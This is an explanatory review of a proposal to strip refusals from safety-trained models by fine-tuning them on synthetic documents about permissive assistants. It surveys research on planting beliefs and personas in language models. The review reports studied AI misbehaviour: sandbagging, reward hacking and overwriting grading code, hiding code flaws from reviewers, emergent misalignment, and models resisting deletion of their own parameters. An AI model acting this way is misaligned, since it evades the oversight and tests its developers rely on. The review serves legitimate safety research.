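# Training safety-trained models on synthetic documents to make them willing to answer harmful requests

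## What is the method, and why would anyone want it?

Developers train most chat models to refuse requests they judge harmful. Some research needs a version that answers these requests, especially tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The usual way to get one is to train the model on examples of an assistant complying. A newer proposal is to train it instead on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary web text and describe the model, or AI assistants in general, as answering such requests. The documents would contain no harmful answers, so the model would have to draw its answers from what it had already learned or make them up.

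The proposal dates from July 2025. Researchers have since used such documents as part of larger training recipes, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses them alone for this purpose.

### How a model comes to refuse

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters over a very large body of text until the model predicts each next word fragment well. The model learns most of what it knows about chemistry, law or cooking at this stage, including dangerous material unless the developer filtered it out. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

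In chat fine-tuning, the next stage, the developer trains the model on conversations in which an assistant answers a user, until the model takes the assistant's role by default. Researchers call the resulting character, with its stable traits and way of describing itself, a persona.

Refusal training then teaches that assistant to decline harmful requests. The model may imitate written refusals, or it may go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In practice the two later stages overlap. Several papers call a model with this training HHH, for helpful, honest and harmless. Some developers also write a document, called a constitution, that describes the character they want the model to have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes pretraining the model on public, private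 and synthetic data, then training it further towards the values in the company's constitution.

Refusal training changes a model's willingness to answer, but doesn't necessarily remove its knowledge. A model can know an answer and refuse to give it, or comply and be wrong. Here, a model "knows" an answer if some prompt, or some further training that does not contain the answer, could get the model to produce it, a process called elicitation. In a test described in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic checked whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. The finished model refused, which did not show whether it had the ability. A helpful-only version, trained to comply with all requests, fell well short of the ability the task required.

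For the same reason, a compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model tries to answer) is incomplete without a measure of whether the answers are correct. On its own, it counts confident but wrong answers as successes.

### Showing answers, or describing an assistant that answers

Anti-refusal training shows a model examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model learns to do the same. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger built a simple form of it in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. They trained models to imitate compliant responses to harmful prompts, then rewarded compliance in reinforcement learning, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

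In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model writes many texts that take a chosen claim for granted, and researchers train the target model on them much as if they were more pretraining data. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) lists news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary among the genres. Researchers have mostly used SDF to plant facts about the world, but the method covered here plants a claim about the assistant.

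An invented example is a local newspaper's profile of a hospital librarian who mentions in passing that the assistant on her desk answers whatever she asks and never lectures her. The article contains no harmful request or answer for the model to copy. Training on such articles changes the model's behavior only if it applies what it learned about assistants to conversations that don't mention newspapers or librarians. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means acting on information that the model learned in training and that does not appear in the prompt.

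The planted claim that the assistant answers every request is false of a safety-trained model when the synthetic documents are written, but it becomes true if the training works. In contrast, if synthetic textbooks give the wrong boiling point for water, that claim stays false however firmly the model comes to believe it.

Unlike related methods, this one uses no ground-truth harmful data in training, meaning no harmful requests paired with correct answers. Researchers may still keep correct answers aside and use them to grade the model after training. Grading would be hard without them, since a grader who does not know the right answer cannot tell it from a plausible wrong one.

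### Where the idea comes from

Julian Stastny proposed the idea in *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, a blog post published on 4 July 2025 by Redwood Research, which works largely on how to use AI systems safely when their developers cannot trust them. Stastny asks whether researchers who are free to train a model can get it to respond correctly to harmful requests without using ground truth. The first approach he lists is synthetic document finetuning (SDF) "to shape the model's persona". He gives little more detail, does not specify what the documents should contain, and reports no result for them.

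The synthetic documents would have to compete with the other entries on the list. One is to train the model only to say that it is happy to help, and let it produce the rest of the answer itself. Another is reinforcement learning in which a second model grades how useful each answer is. The grading model may happen to know the correct answers, but the researchers may not train it on them either, since that would be an obvious way around the rule. Stastny also suggests testing whether the effect carries over from one harmful subject to another, and whether a small amount of ground-truth data helps. Using that data would relax the rule to measure how much it worsens the results.

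He also sets conditions on the test questions. They should be harmful enough that even models with a reputation for permissiveness refuse them, and a source other than a language model must be able to settle unambiguously whether an answer is right. The first condition is presumably there because, if another available model would answer the questions, a researcher could train on its answers and wouldn't need documents.

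Stastny wanted a stand-in for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, rather than a better helpful-only model. A refusing model resembles a sandbagging one in that both withhold something they could provide. Later in 2025, Redwood Research listed the project again in a collection of what it called "less polished project proposals".

### Who needs a model that does not refuse

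The method is mainly useful to people who test models for dangerous capabilities. They want to know what a model could do for a determined user who got past its safeguards, and refusals make the model look less capable than it is.

Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. If a version with the same knowledge had refused two-thirds of the questions, spread evenly over the test, it would have scored about 0.20, just under the experts, and a careless reader would have thought it much less capable. To guard against this, Anthropic runs its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only version, and reports the highest score as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

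In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic describes its expert red teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests on known biological weapons as "prone to refusal-based underperformance". It took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but that snapshot also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes the lapses do not significantly affect its conclusions. Still, even a leading developer's helpful-only model does not comply reliably, so a better way of making one would be useful.

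Khursheed and colleagues point to a second use, in AI research. A developer may want a model's help in training new models with different values. A model with firm values of its own might resist, so one that simply follows instructions would be easier to work with.

Developers already make helpful-only models, though they publish little about how, so it isn't obvious why anyone would insist on training one without correct harmful answers. The reasons are mostly inferred, since nobody seems to have measured what a set of such answers costs to produce or keep.

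The most obvious reason is that a large, checked collection of correct answers to questions about weapons is itself dangerous. Someone has to write it, others have to review it, and it has to be stored on a server.

Having experts write and verify the training answers is probably expensive too, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic skipped expert red teaming and human trials for Opus 5, which did not go beyond the abilities of an earlier Anthropic model, and grouped them with other "resource-intensive evaluations requiring human participants". These are tests rather than training data, but the experts needed for both would come from the same small pool.

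The strongest reason to want the method is that sometimes only the model has the answer. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that might withhold a zero-day in Linux, a flaw that the operating system's maintainers do not know about. No one else could write the correct answer to train on. Training on ground truth is therefore impossible in principle, which leaves only methods that change the model's willingness to answer.

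Training on synthetic documents also avoids a measurement problem. If testers fine-tune a model on correct answers about pathogens and it then scores well on pathogen questions, they have to ask whether it already knew the material or learned it from the fine-tuning. Documents about an assistant's character contain no virology, so training on them doesn't raise this question.

Some researchers would add side effects to the list. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning, and attributes this to the helpful-only training. Further training on harmless data sometimes raised the score, at most tripling it. The misalignment was slight and confined to a few narrow areas, and the paper leaves open whether other models behave the same way. The result suggests that training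 a model to comply can also change its other behavior, but it is not evidence about whether training on synthetic documents would do less damage.

For most requests, the reasons to use the method are convenience and caution. A developer could instead train on examples of compliant answers, which don't have to be correct to teach compliance, and a developer who already has a permissive model can use it to write those examples for the next one. The case for the method is compelling only when no available model is willing to answer a request and no available person is able to.

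### What kinds of evidence exist

With no direct test, the evidence comes from experiments that share some part of the method.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) "often (but not always)" implants genuine beliefs in a model. The method works only if the documents implant such a belief and the model then acts on it.

Other studies look at conduct directly. The closest in form is Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The documents discussed this tendency in Anthropic's model Claude without demonstrating it, and training on them could increase or reduce the behaviour. Stastny's suggestion relies on the same mechanism but applies it to a different trait. Hu and colleagues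 ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, and a habit of gaming tests may well be easier to change than a refusal the developer deliberately trained in.

A larger group of experiments combines documents with other kinds of training. Anthropic reports that it aligns Claude with documents that fit its constitution, demonstrations of good answers to hard questions, and reinforcement learning, and that all three lower the rate of misbehaviour in scenarios designed to elicit it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a similar sequence of documents, question-and-answer training and reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues pursued the opposite aim and wrote a constitution for an assistant that never refuses, so their work is the closest to the proposal. But they gave their models anti-refusal training with demonstrations of compliance before adding the documents, so the finished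 models' compliance is not evidence that documents alone would produce it.

At least one result is negative. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The aim was to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to broadly harmful behaviour, but the documents did not prevent it. The experiment did not concern refusal, but like the proposal, it tried to change a model's behaviour by training it on documents about what kind of assistant it is.

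## How do synthetic documents change what a model believes?

Experiments that used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to plant false facts about the world give the best evidence on when documents change a model's answers. Each false fact, such as the wrong oven temperature for a cake, has a true version, so a tester can ask a question and see which version the model uses.

### From a claim to a collection of documents

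*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that later studies have followed. It starts with a long description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model extracts key facts from the description, lists kinds of document where each fact might naturally appear, then plans and writes individual documents. It revises the drafts to remove placeholders and any passages that revert to the true version. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict the documents' text.

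The long description is meant to keep the documents consistent. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, documents written without a shared answer could disagree about whether a year would still be the same length.

The documents also need to vary. Suppose the training text were one sentence, repeated thousands of times, giving 450°F as the right temperature for baking a cake (the usual figure is 350°F). The model could predict that sentence perfectly by memorising it, and training wouldn't push it to use the figure anywhere else. Now suppose the text includes a recipe, an oven manual, a report on a bakery fire and a chef's memoir, all of which assume cakes bake at 450°F. Changing what the model has stored about baking would help it predict all of them, while memorising one would help little with the rest, so training should favour that change.

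This account of the mechanism is an inference, but an experiment by Slocum and colleagues fits it. They kept the number of documents fixed and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that only paraphrased the description. The number of prompts made little difference when they asked the model about the planted fact directly, but a large difference when they asked about the fact's consequences.

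Wang and colleagues had found that paraphrases did about as well as documents on their strictest test. The two results are compatible because the questions in that test are about the claim itself. The claim's consequences matter more for changing an assistant's answers to requests that the documents never mention.

Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor drafts in different ways. Making the documents more consistent and more direct substantially raised the model's belief in their claims, while making them more realistic did little. It also did not matter whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught a model about events that were not in its earlier training data roughly as well as real news articles did.

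Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts greatly increased belief, but they later discovered that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never received the description of the invented world. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. The unrevised documents had sometimes contradicted the description, so the mistake is more evidence that consistency matters.

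### Which claims the models accepted

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and repeated them on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They tried twelve false claims. Four were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the announcement of a $5 billion AI project called Gateway in place of the real $500 billion Stargate. Another four were false versions of earlier events, such as twelve countries bidding to host the 2034 World Cup, when only Saudi Arabia did. The last four were what they called egregiously false, including claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are.

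They measured belief in four ways:

- multiple-choice questions about the details of the planted story;
- multiple-choice questions that offered the true answer and the planted one;
- open questions, with a second model judging which version the answer fitted;
- a direct comparison, in which the model read full accounts of both versions and reasoned about which was more likely to be true.

Training moved the models towards the planted version on both kinds of multiple-choice question and on the open questions, in all three groups of claims. It had less effect on the direct comparison, where belief in the planted version was highest for recent events, lower for earlier ones and lowest for egregious falsehoods, for which the models often identified the true version.

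The scores for recent events should be read with caution. Wang and colleagues chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so even an untrained model often rated the false version as more likely. The scores also exclude open questions that a model declined to answer on the grounds that the events happened after its training data ended. The trained model declined about 20% of the open questions for this reason, and the untrained model about 50%.

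A model trained on synthetic documents can learn to apply a false law and still recognise the true one. After training on documents about a false inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it picked the correct inverse square law when it read accounts of both and had to choose.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether they could weaken the planted beliefs. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles lowered its score on the direct comparison only slightly. Putting the true account in the prompt had a larger effect and reversed the answers on the multiple-choice questions that offered both versions. Further training on unrelated mathematics did not weaken the beliefs.

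More capable models were no harder to convince. Belief in the egregious claims stayed roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Slocum and colleagues found that it stayed flat or rose with model size in several other families. But the Claude models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for today's far more capable models.

### How deep the beliefs go

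A model can repeat a planted claim without using it in its reasoning, or use it but abandon it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", which has three parts. Generality is whether the model applies the claim in tasks and reasoning where it is only indirectly relevant. Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument. Internal representation is whether the model's internal activity when it reads the claim resembles its activity when it reads true statements.

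They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. AlphaEdit directly changes selected parameters to replace one association with another.

To test whether the false temperature in the cake example generalized, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. With both prompting and SDF, the model used the false temperature in such answers. AlphaEdit mostly failed because it works on short statements linking a subject to an object, and the planted stories were hard to break into such statements. Short statements lost the context that tied them to the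 rest of the story, and longer ones made the association that the method was supposed to change less clear.

Planted facts held up better under challenge when models learned them through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) than when they were given in a prompt. In one test, a second model argued against the planted fact over four turns and pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained with SDF usually kept to it and sometimes argued back, citing details from the invented world.

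Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers. They tried four ways of making it reason more, but none consistently reduced its belief in the claims, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They suggest caution about this result because current training may give models little practice in questioning their beliefs, and later models might get more.

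Researchers tested internal representation with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether it is processing a true or a false statement. A probe trained on ordinary facts usually classified the planted claims as true and the real ones as false. This happened with both prompting and SDF, but prompted models stopped asserting the planted claims under pressure, which suggests that the probe is a weak test of belief.

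A stricter probe was less likely to classify planted false facts as true. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects with nothing planted. They trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the planted facts were true, a probe could not succeed merely by recognising which statements came from synthetic documents.

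| Kind of false claim | Example | Under questioning and argument | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Belief held | Missed every one |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Belief held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Belief mostly held | Detected them |
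| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Belief was fragile | Detected them |

The success of SDF therefore depends heavily on how plausible the false claim is. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to answers that fitted each claim. This probability predicted success well on most measures, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between facts. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

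Nobody seems to have measured how plausible models find the claim that an assistant answers every request. Permissive assistants exist, and models have presumably read about them, so a document about an invented one may not seem implausible. But the claim that the model itself answers every request conflicts with its refusal training. If plausibility works the same way for character as for facts, the model may more easily accept documents about assistants in general, but these would have a weaker connection to its own conduct.

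### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Even a well-planted fact has to come up at the right moment. Researchers call this salience, and it can go wrong in either direction.

Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents alone makes a fact too salient. They taught one model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had produced strong trial results and won unanimous approval. The model then brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Some models could also name the planted subject when told they had recently been trained on false information. These models named it about as often when told the information was true, which suggests they were reporting what the training had made prominent and had not detected that it was false.

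Adding ordinary web text to the training data reduced the problem, as did marking the start of each synthetic document, which teaches the model to raise the subject only when the mark is present. Neither measure strongly reduced the model's belief in the documents' claims.

When researchers plant a fact to change how a model acts, the model may recall the fact when asked about it but not use it in a task, because nothing in the task triggers the fact. Suppose a model has learned that a company's auditors reject any program without written error messages. It may state the rule correctly when asked, yet leave out the messages when it writes a program for that company. Training a model to stop mentioning a fact everywhere can make this failure more likely.

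A safety-trained model could fail in the same way. After training on documents about a permissive assistant, it might say that assistants like itself answer everything, then refuse the next harmful request. It may well refuse because the request looks much more like the examples in its refusal training than like a synthetic document such as a newspaper profile. A researcher who only asked the model about its character would wrongly conclude that the training had worked, so the model has to be tested on harmful requests too.

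A planted belief can change a model's behavior. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes documents that gave a model a belief about oversight, tied to a particular workplace and written cue. The researchers then changed the workplace, the cue or both, and measured sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on a test of dangerous capabilities. Across six variants, the sandbagging rate rose from 47% before training to 86% after. In a plain version of the task, where the belief was irrelevant, the model did not sandbag before or after training. The documents therefore changed its behavior selectively, and in settings they had not described. But the model already sandbagged in nearly half the cases, so the training strengthened an existing tendency, whereas documents about a permissive assistant would have to overcome a safety-trained model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

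Wang and colleagues report an odder case, in which a model acted on a claim it could recognise as false. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in code, and used documents to teach it that human reviewers always skip code under a comment telling them to ignore it. The model sometimes began adding such comments when it planted a flaw, yet its measured belief in the claim was near zero when it compared the true and false accounts directly. Stating the claim in the system prompt also produced the comments, so SDF was unnecessary. Still, a claim may affect what a model does even if the model rejects it on reflection.

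### Is this belief?

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. A sceptic might say that a model has only a collection of response habits, that SDF adds some more, and that each test samples a few of them. On this view, calling the result a belief implies a consistency that the model may not have.

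A model trained on synthetic documents may only be pretending to believe them. It has read a great deal of fiction, and could treat thousands of documents about an impossible kind of gravity as more fiction. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that the planted facts were true. It scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered both the true and the planted answer, so high scores on those tests can't distinguish belief from pretence. But its scores dropped when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning, and the scores of models trained with SDF dropped much less. Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF does something other than make models pretend.

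That is a reasonable reply, though a pretence learned through fine-tuning could be more persistent than one requested in a prompt. A harder test would use a false claim that could injure the user if the model acted on it, since a safety-trained model would then have a reason to stop pretending.

Probing a model's internals gives only partial evidence of what it believes. The stricter probe could identify most planted falsehoods, which seems to suggest that the model disbelieved them. But Slocum and colleagues point out that a model can represent two claims differently without disbelieving either. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on that difference in tone.

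*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a tool called a Jacobian lens to translate activity in the middle of the model into words, then counts how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appear while the model is answering. In a model trained with SDF on a particular false fact, these words rarely appeared for that fact, but they did appear for false facts the model hadn't been trained on. This is better evidence of belief than an answer alone, because a model that was only answering as if the statement were true would presumably still represent it internally as false.

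In the same work, the researchers wanted a model to accept any false fact given in its prompt, so they used reinforcement learning to reward it for acting on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. Belief scores went up, but the researchers acknowledge that the training may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt. They warn that training against a metric makes that metric harder to trust.

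The same researchers also found that ordinary SDF, with one false fact per model, blurred the distinction between real and invented things. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to measure how far a planted belief spreads in small Llama models. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the planted belief shifted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the planted belief did not always spread strongly to related ones.

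If the goal is to stop a model from refusing, and the change in behaviour is broad and lasts, it hardly matters whether its cause should be called "belief". It would still be a problem if the model were only pretending, because a model playing a permissive character might write something that only sounds like an answer, or drop the character when a request is serious enough.

Claims about a model itself are also harder to test than claims about gravity or cakes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gave models false facts about their own situation and measured only whether their behaviour changed. It does not call the result belief, because a model that accepts such a fact and one that merely goes along with it can behave the same way. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and note that their findings may not apply to planting values or larger systems of belief.

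## Why would describing an assistant change how it acts?

A model may learn from synthetic documents that AI assistants answer every request but still not act on it, as can happen with other planted facts. When the fact is about assistants, the model also has to apply it to itself.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this step with a story adapted from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He now knows this, but he won't look for the medicine until he realizes that he might be Brad Pitt. He lacks what philosophers call self-locating knowledge.

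### Chatbots that a model has only read about

Later research on out-of-context reasoning builds on an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. For instance, Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots but no examples of their replies. Then they prompted it with a chatbot's name and a question, and counted how often it replied as that chatbot would. It had to reply at once, so it couldn't write down the description first and then follow it.

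The researchers first described each chatbot in one sentence, repeated 300 times. The trained model succeeded on at most 6% of questions, compared with 2% for the untrained model, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings of each description, the success rate rose to 17%. They also added demonstrations by three other chatbots so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. The demonstrations did not help without the varied wordings, which helped on their own.

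A success rate of 17% is still low, mostly because the models failed to act on descriptions they could recall. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they improved much less at acting on them. Larger models were better at acting on them. These were pretrained models that had not been taught to refuse anything, so the gap between recalling a description and acting on it appears even without training that opposes the behaviour.

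A harder version of the test named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine one document linking the company to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best average success rate was 9%, from a version of Meta's LLaMA, although with one prompt the GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. With documents about assistants in general, the model similarly has to combine "assistants answer everything" with "I am an assistant". Chat training has presumably made the second fact very familiar, so this combination may be easier than the one in the experiment.

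Berglund and colleagues also trained a model on conflicting descriptions of chatbots, attributed to two invented news outlets, along with demonstrations that matched one outlet more often than the other. For chatbots without demonstrations, the model usually recalled the more reliable outlet's description. It did so 92% of the time when that outlet had been right for three-quarters of the demonstrated chatbots. The experiment measured only recall, but if a safety-trained model treats conflicting evidence in the same way, its own refusals might count as demonstrations that contradict the documents about permissive assistants.

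In their last experiment, a description that rarely affects behaviour by itself strongly affected later training. The researchers rewarded a small LLaMA model for writing positive film reviews, with a reward about ten times larger for writing in German, though the prompt did not mention German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time, while one trained without them never found the larger reward. Even if documents about a permissive assistant produced few compliant answers on their own, reinforcement learning could likewise strengthen that behaviour.

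### Documents about reward hacking

Answering in German is a skill that a prompt can easily request, but a tendency to cheat is closer to a character trait. Hu and colleagues tried to change this tendency in several pretrained models using two sets of documents. One set described Claude as always following the user's intent and never reward hacking, while the other described it as driven to maximise reward and always ready to exploit a flaw. Both sets used vocabulary related to reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models would have to come from what the documents claimed.

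The researchers tested the models on tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from a specification that listed its faults. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5% after training on the documents about honesty. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first kind of training and fell to 2.9% after the second. However, the second-largest model did not cheat more after training on the cheating documents, and the smallest, which struggled to stay on task, did not cheat less after training on the honesty documents.

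The models could also write private notes before answering. In the largest model, the share of notes with reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the documents about cheating, but also to 2.2% with the documents about honest conduct. Some of the honest-conduct documents included the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, which may have taught the model to think about reward even as it cheated less.

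The effect extended to other kinds of tasks. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models a little further training that rewarded only the correct format, then tested them for sycophancy by asking political questions after the user had revealed their own politics. The documents about cheating made the model agree with the user more often, and the documents about honesty made it agree less often. On programming tasks, the model trained on the documents about cheating tried to overwrite its grading code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

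More realistic training afterwards removed the worst of this, whether the models imitated good conversations or practised helpful, honest and harmless behaviour through reinforcement learning. Both methods brought attempts to overwrite the grading code back to about zero and removed the increase in deception, except that one form of reinforcement learning left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Ordinary reward hacking remained slightly higher after every kind of training, though some of these differences may be due to chance. Imitating conversations removed more of the documents' influence than reinforcement learning did, probably because reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts, which the documents have already shaped.

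Hu and colleagues trained on documents first and on conduct afterwards. The proposal reverses that order, because a researcher who wants a helpful-only model would start with one that already refuses and train it on the documents last. Training on the documents last should strengthen their effect, though the model's settled habit of refusing would weaken it. The effect may also be too small. An increase from about 5% to about 9% is a clear scientific result, but a model that complied with 9% of harmful requests would be almost useless for testing dangerous capabilities.

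### Documents about what "Qwen3" believes

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a short research note, is closer to the proposal in one respect, because it is about a finished chat model, made by Alibaba. The researchers wanted to know whether the model predicts what a character called Qwen3 would do or is better described as being that character.

The researchers trained the model on documents that described Qwen3 as holding a particular false belief, such as that a certain enzyme works without lipoic acid, and that also included the truth. If the model predicts a character, it should repeat the error when it plays Qwen3 and avoid it when it plays another assistant. If it is just a helpful and honest assistant that now knows the truth, it should avoid the error under any name. To test this, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before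 a conversation. One prompt identified the model as Qwen3, one identified it as Claude, one was a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, and one asked for the best possible imitation of Qwen3. They also tested the model with no system prompt.

The model reported under every condition that Qwen3 makes the error. It made the error itself mainly when the prompt called it Qwen3, and most often when the prompt asked it to imitate Qwen3. In examples the researchers picked to show the contrast, it answered "True" as Qwen3 and "False" as Claude when asked whether the enzyme can function without lipoic acid.

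The effect was much weaker when the false belief could hurt the user. The model was less likely to repeat a false reassurance about a toxic compound. When the documents claimed that Qwen3 thinks eating laundry detergent pods is safe, the model repeated this almost only when the prompt asked for an imitation. Some harmless beliefs were also exceptions. The model did not adopt one about haemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space just as often when it was playing Claude.

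The researchers suggest that the model's trained concern for safety partly cancels its tendency to predict the character. They doubt that the harmful beliefs were simply less plausible, since other work has planted much stranger claims in models. A commenter on the note suggests instead that one process predicts what the character would write and another suppresses whole categories of output, whoever the character is. If refusals work like that, documents about the assistant's character might change only the first process.

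One test used documents that described Qwen3 as refusing innocent questions about China but included no examples of such refusals. After training on them, the model declined to suggest suitable gifts for a funeral in Beijing when acting as Qwen3, but suggested several when acting as Claude. Documents alone can therefore change when a chat model refuses. But these documents made the model refuse more, as its safety training already had, while the proposal depends on documents making a model refuse less.

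Two results make the effect look fragile. When the model reasoned before answering, it needed more than six times as much training to reach the same level of false belief. The researchers also repeated Hu and colleagues' experiment with documents about Qwen3. When a short prompt identified the model as Qwen3, its sycophancy rose or fell as the documents described, but with the long, realistic prompt, the two sets of documents produced similar results.

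The researchers call their findings a negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They also think it very plausible that the model was treating "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act out what its training documents described. Acting may be enough to get answers, but a researcher would then depend on the prompt to keep the model in character.

The experiment may underestimate how much documents about a permissive assistant could change a model's behavior. Its documents presented the beliefs as mistakes, which gives a helpful model a reason to avoid them. Documents written for the proposal could present answering harmful requests as ordinary good service, though they would still have to overcome the model's trained refusals.

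### Is the assistant a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such results by comparing the model to an author. To predict text, a pretrained model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave. Chat training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. On this view, a document that describes the Assistant is also evidence about that character, so it should affect behavior the way a training example does. The paper cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds certain annotations to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the annotations when it could tell it was being evaluated.

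The main support for this account comes from emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to give bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and the model became malicious in other fields too. After training on incorrect car advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. A character who deliberately gives dangerous advice about car repair might well recommend bank robbery too, even though the subjects are unrelated.

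The researchers looked for this character inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. A feature they named "toxic persona" was more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responded to attempts to get around safety training by asking the model to play a role. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models, so the feature was a cause of the behaviour. Some reasoning models that went through similar training named a different character in their reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona.

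A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports the opposite change in another feature, which is normally active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. After training on bad advice, this feature's activation fell more than any other's. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested. The post suggests that adopting a new persona may generally involve suppressing the default one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concludes that the default assistant combines many character types and that models can drift away from it.

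If refusing is part of the default character, documents could weaken that character by strengthening a more permissive one. But the OpenAI experiments changed the character through examples of bad answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training on human-written documents linked to these features did not produce emergent misalignment. Training produced it only when the researchers had a model turn the documents' subjects into pairs of instructions and responses. The documents were ordinary web text on suggestive subjects and made no claims about an assistant, so the result does not refute the proposal. But it suggests that the form of the text matters as well as the subject.

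In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues in which the assistant explains what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it is its file of parameters, for example, and another that it is the process currently running. The researchers filtered out every preference, intention and value judgement, so the dialogues never showed the behaviour they wanted to change. They then asked the models to approve or reject plans to delete or end one of these things. Models that identified with their parameters rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than before training, and models that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. When the plan threatened something else, rejection rates mostly stayed the same or fell.

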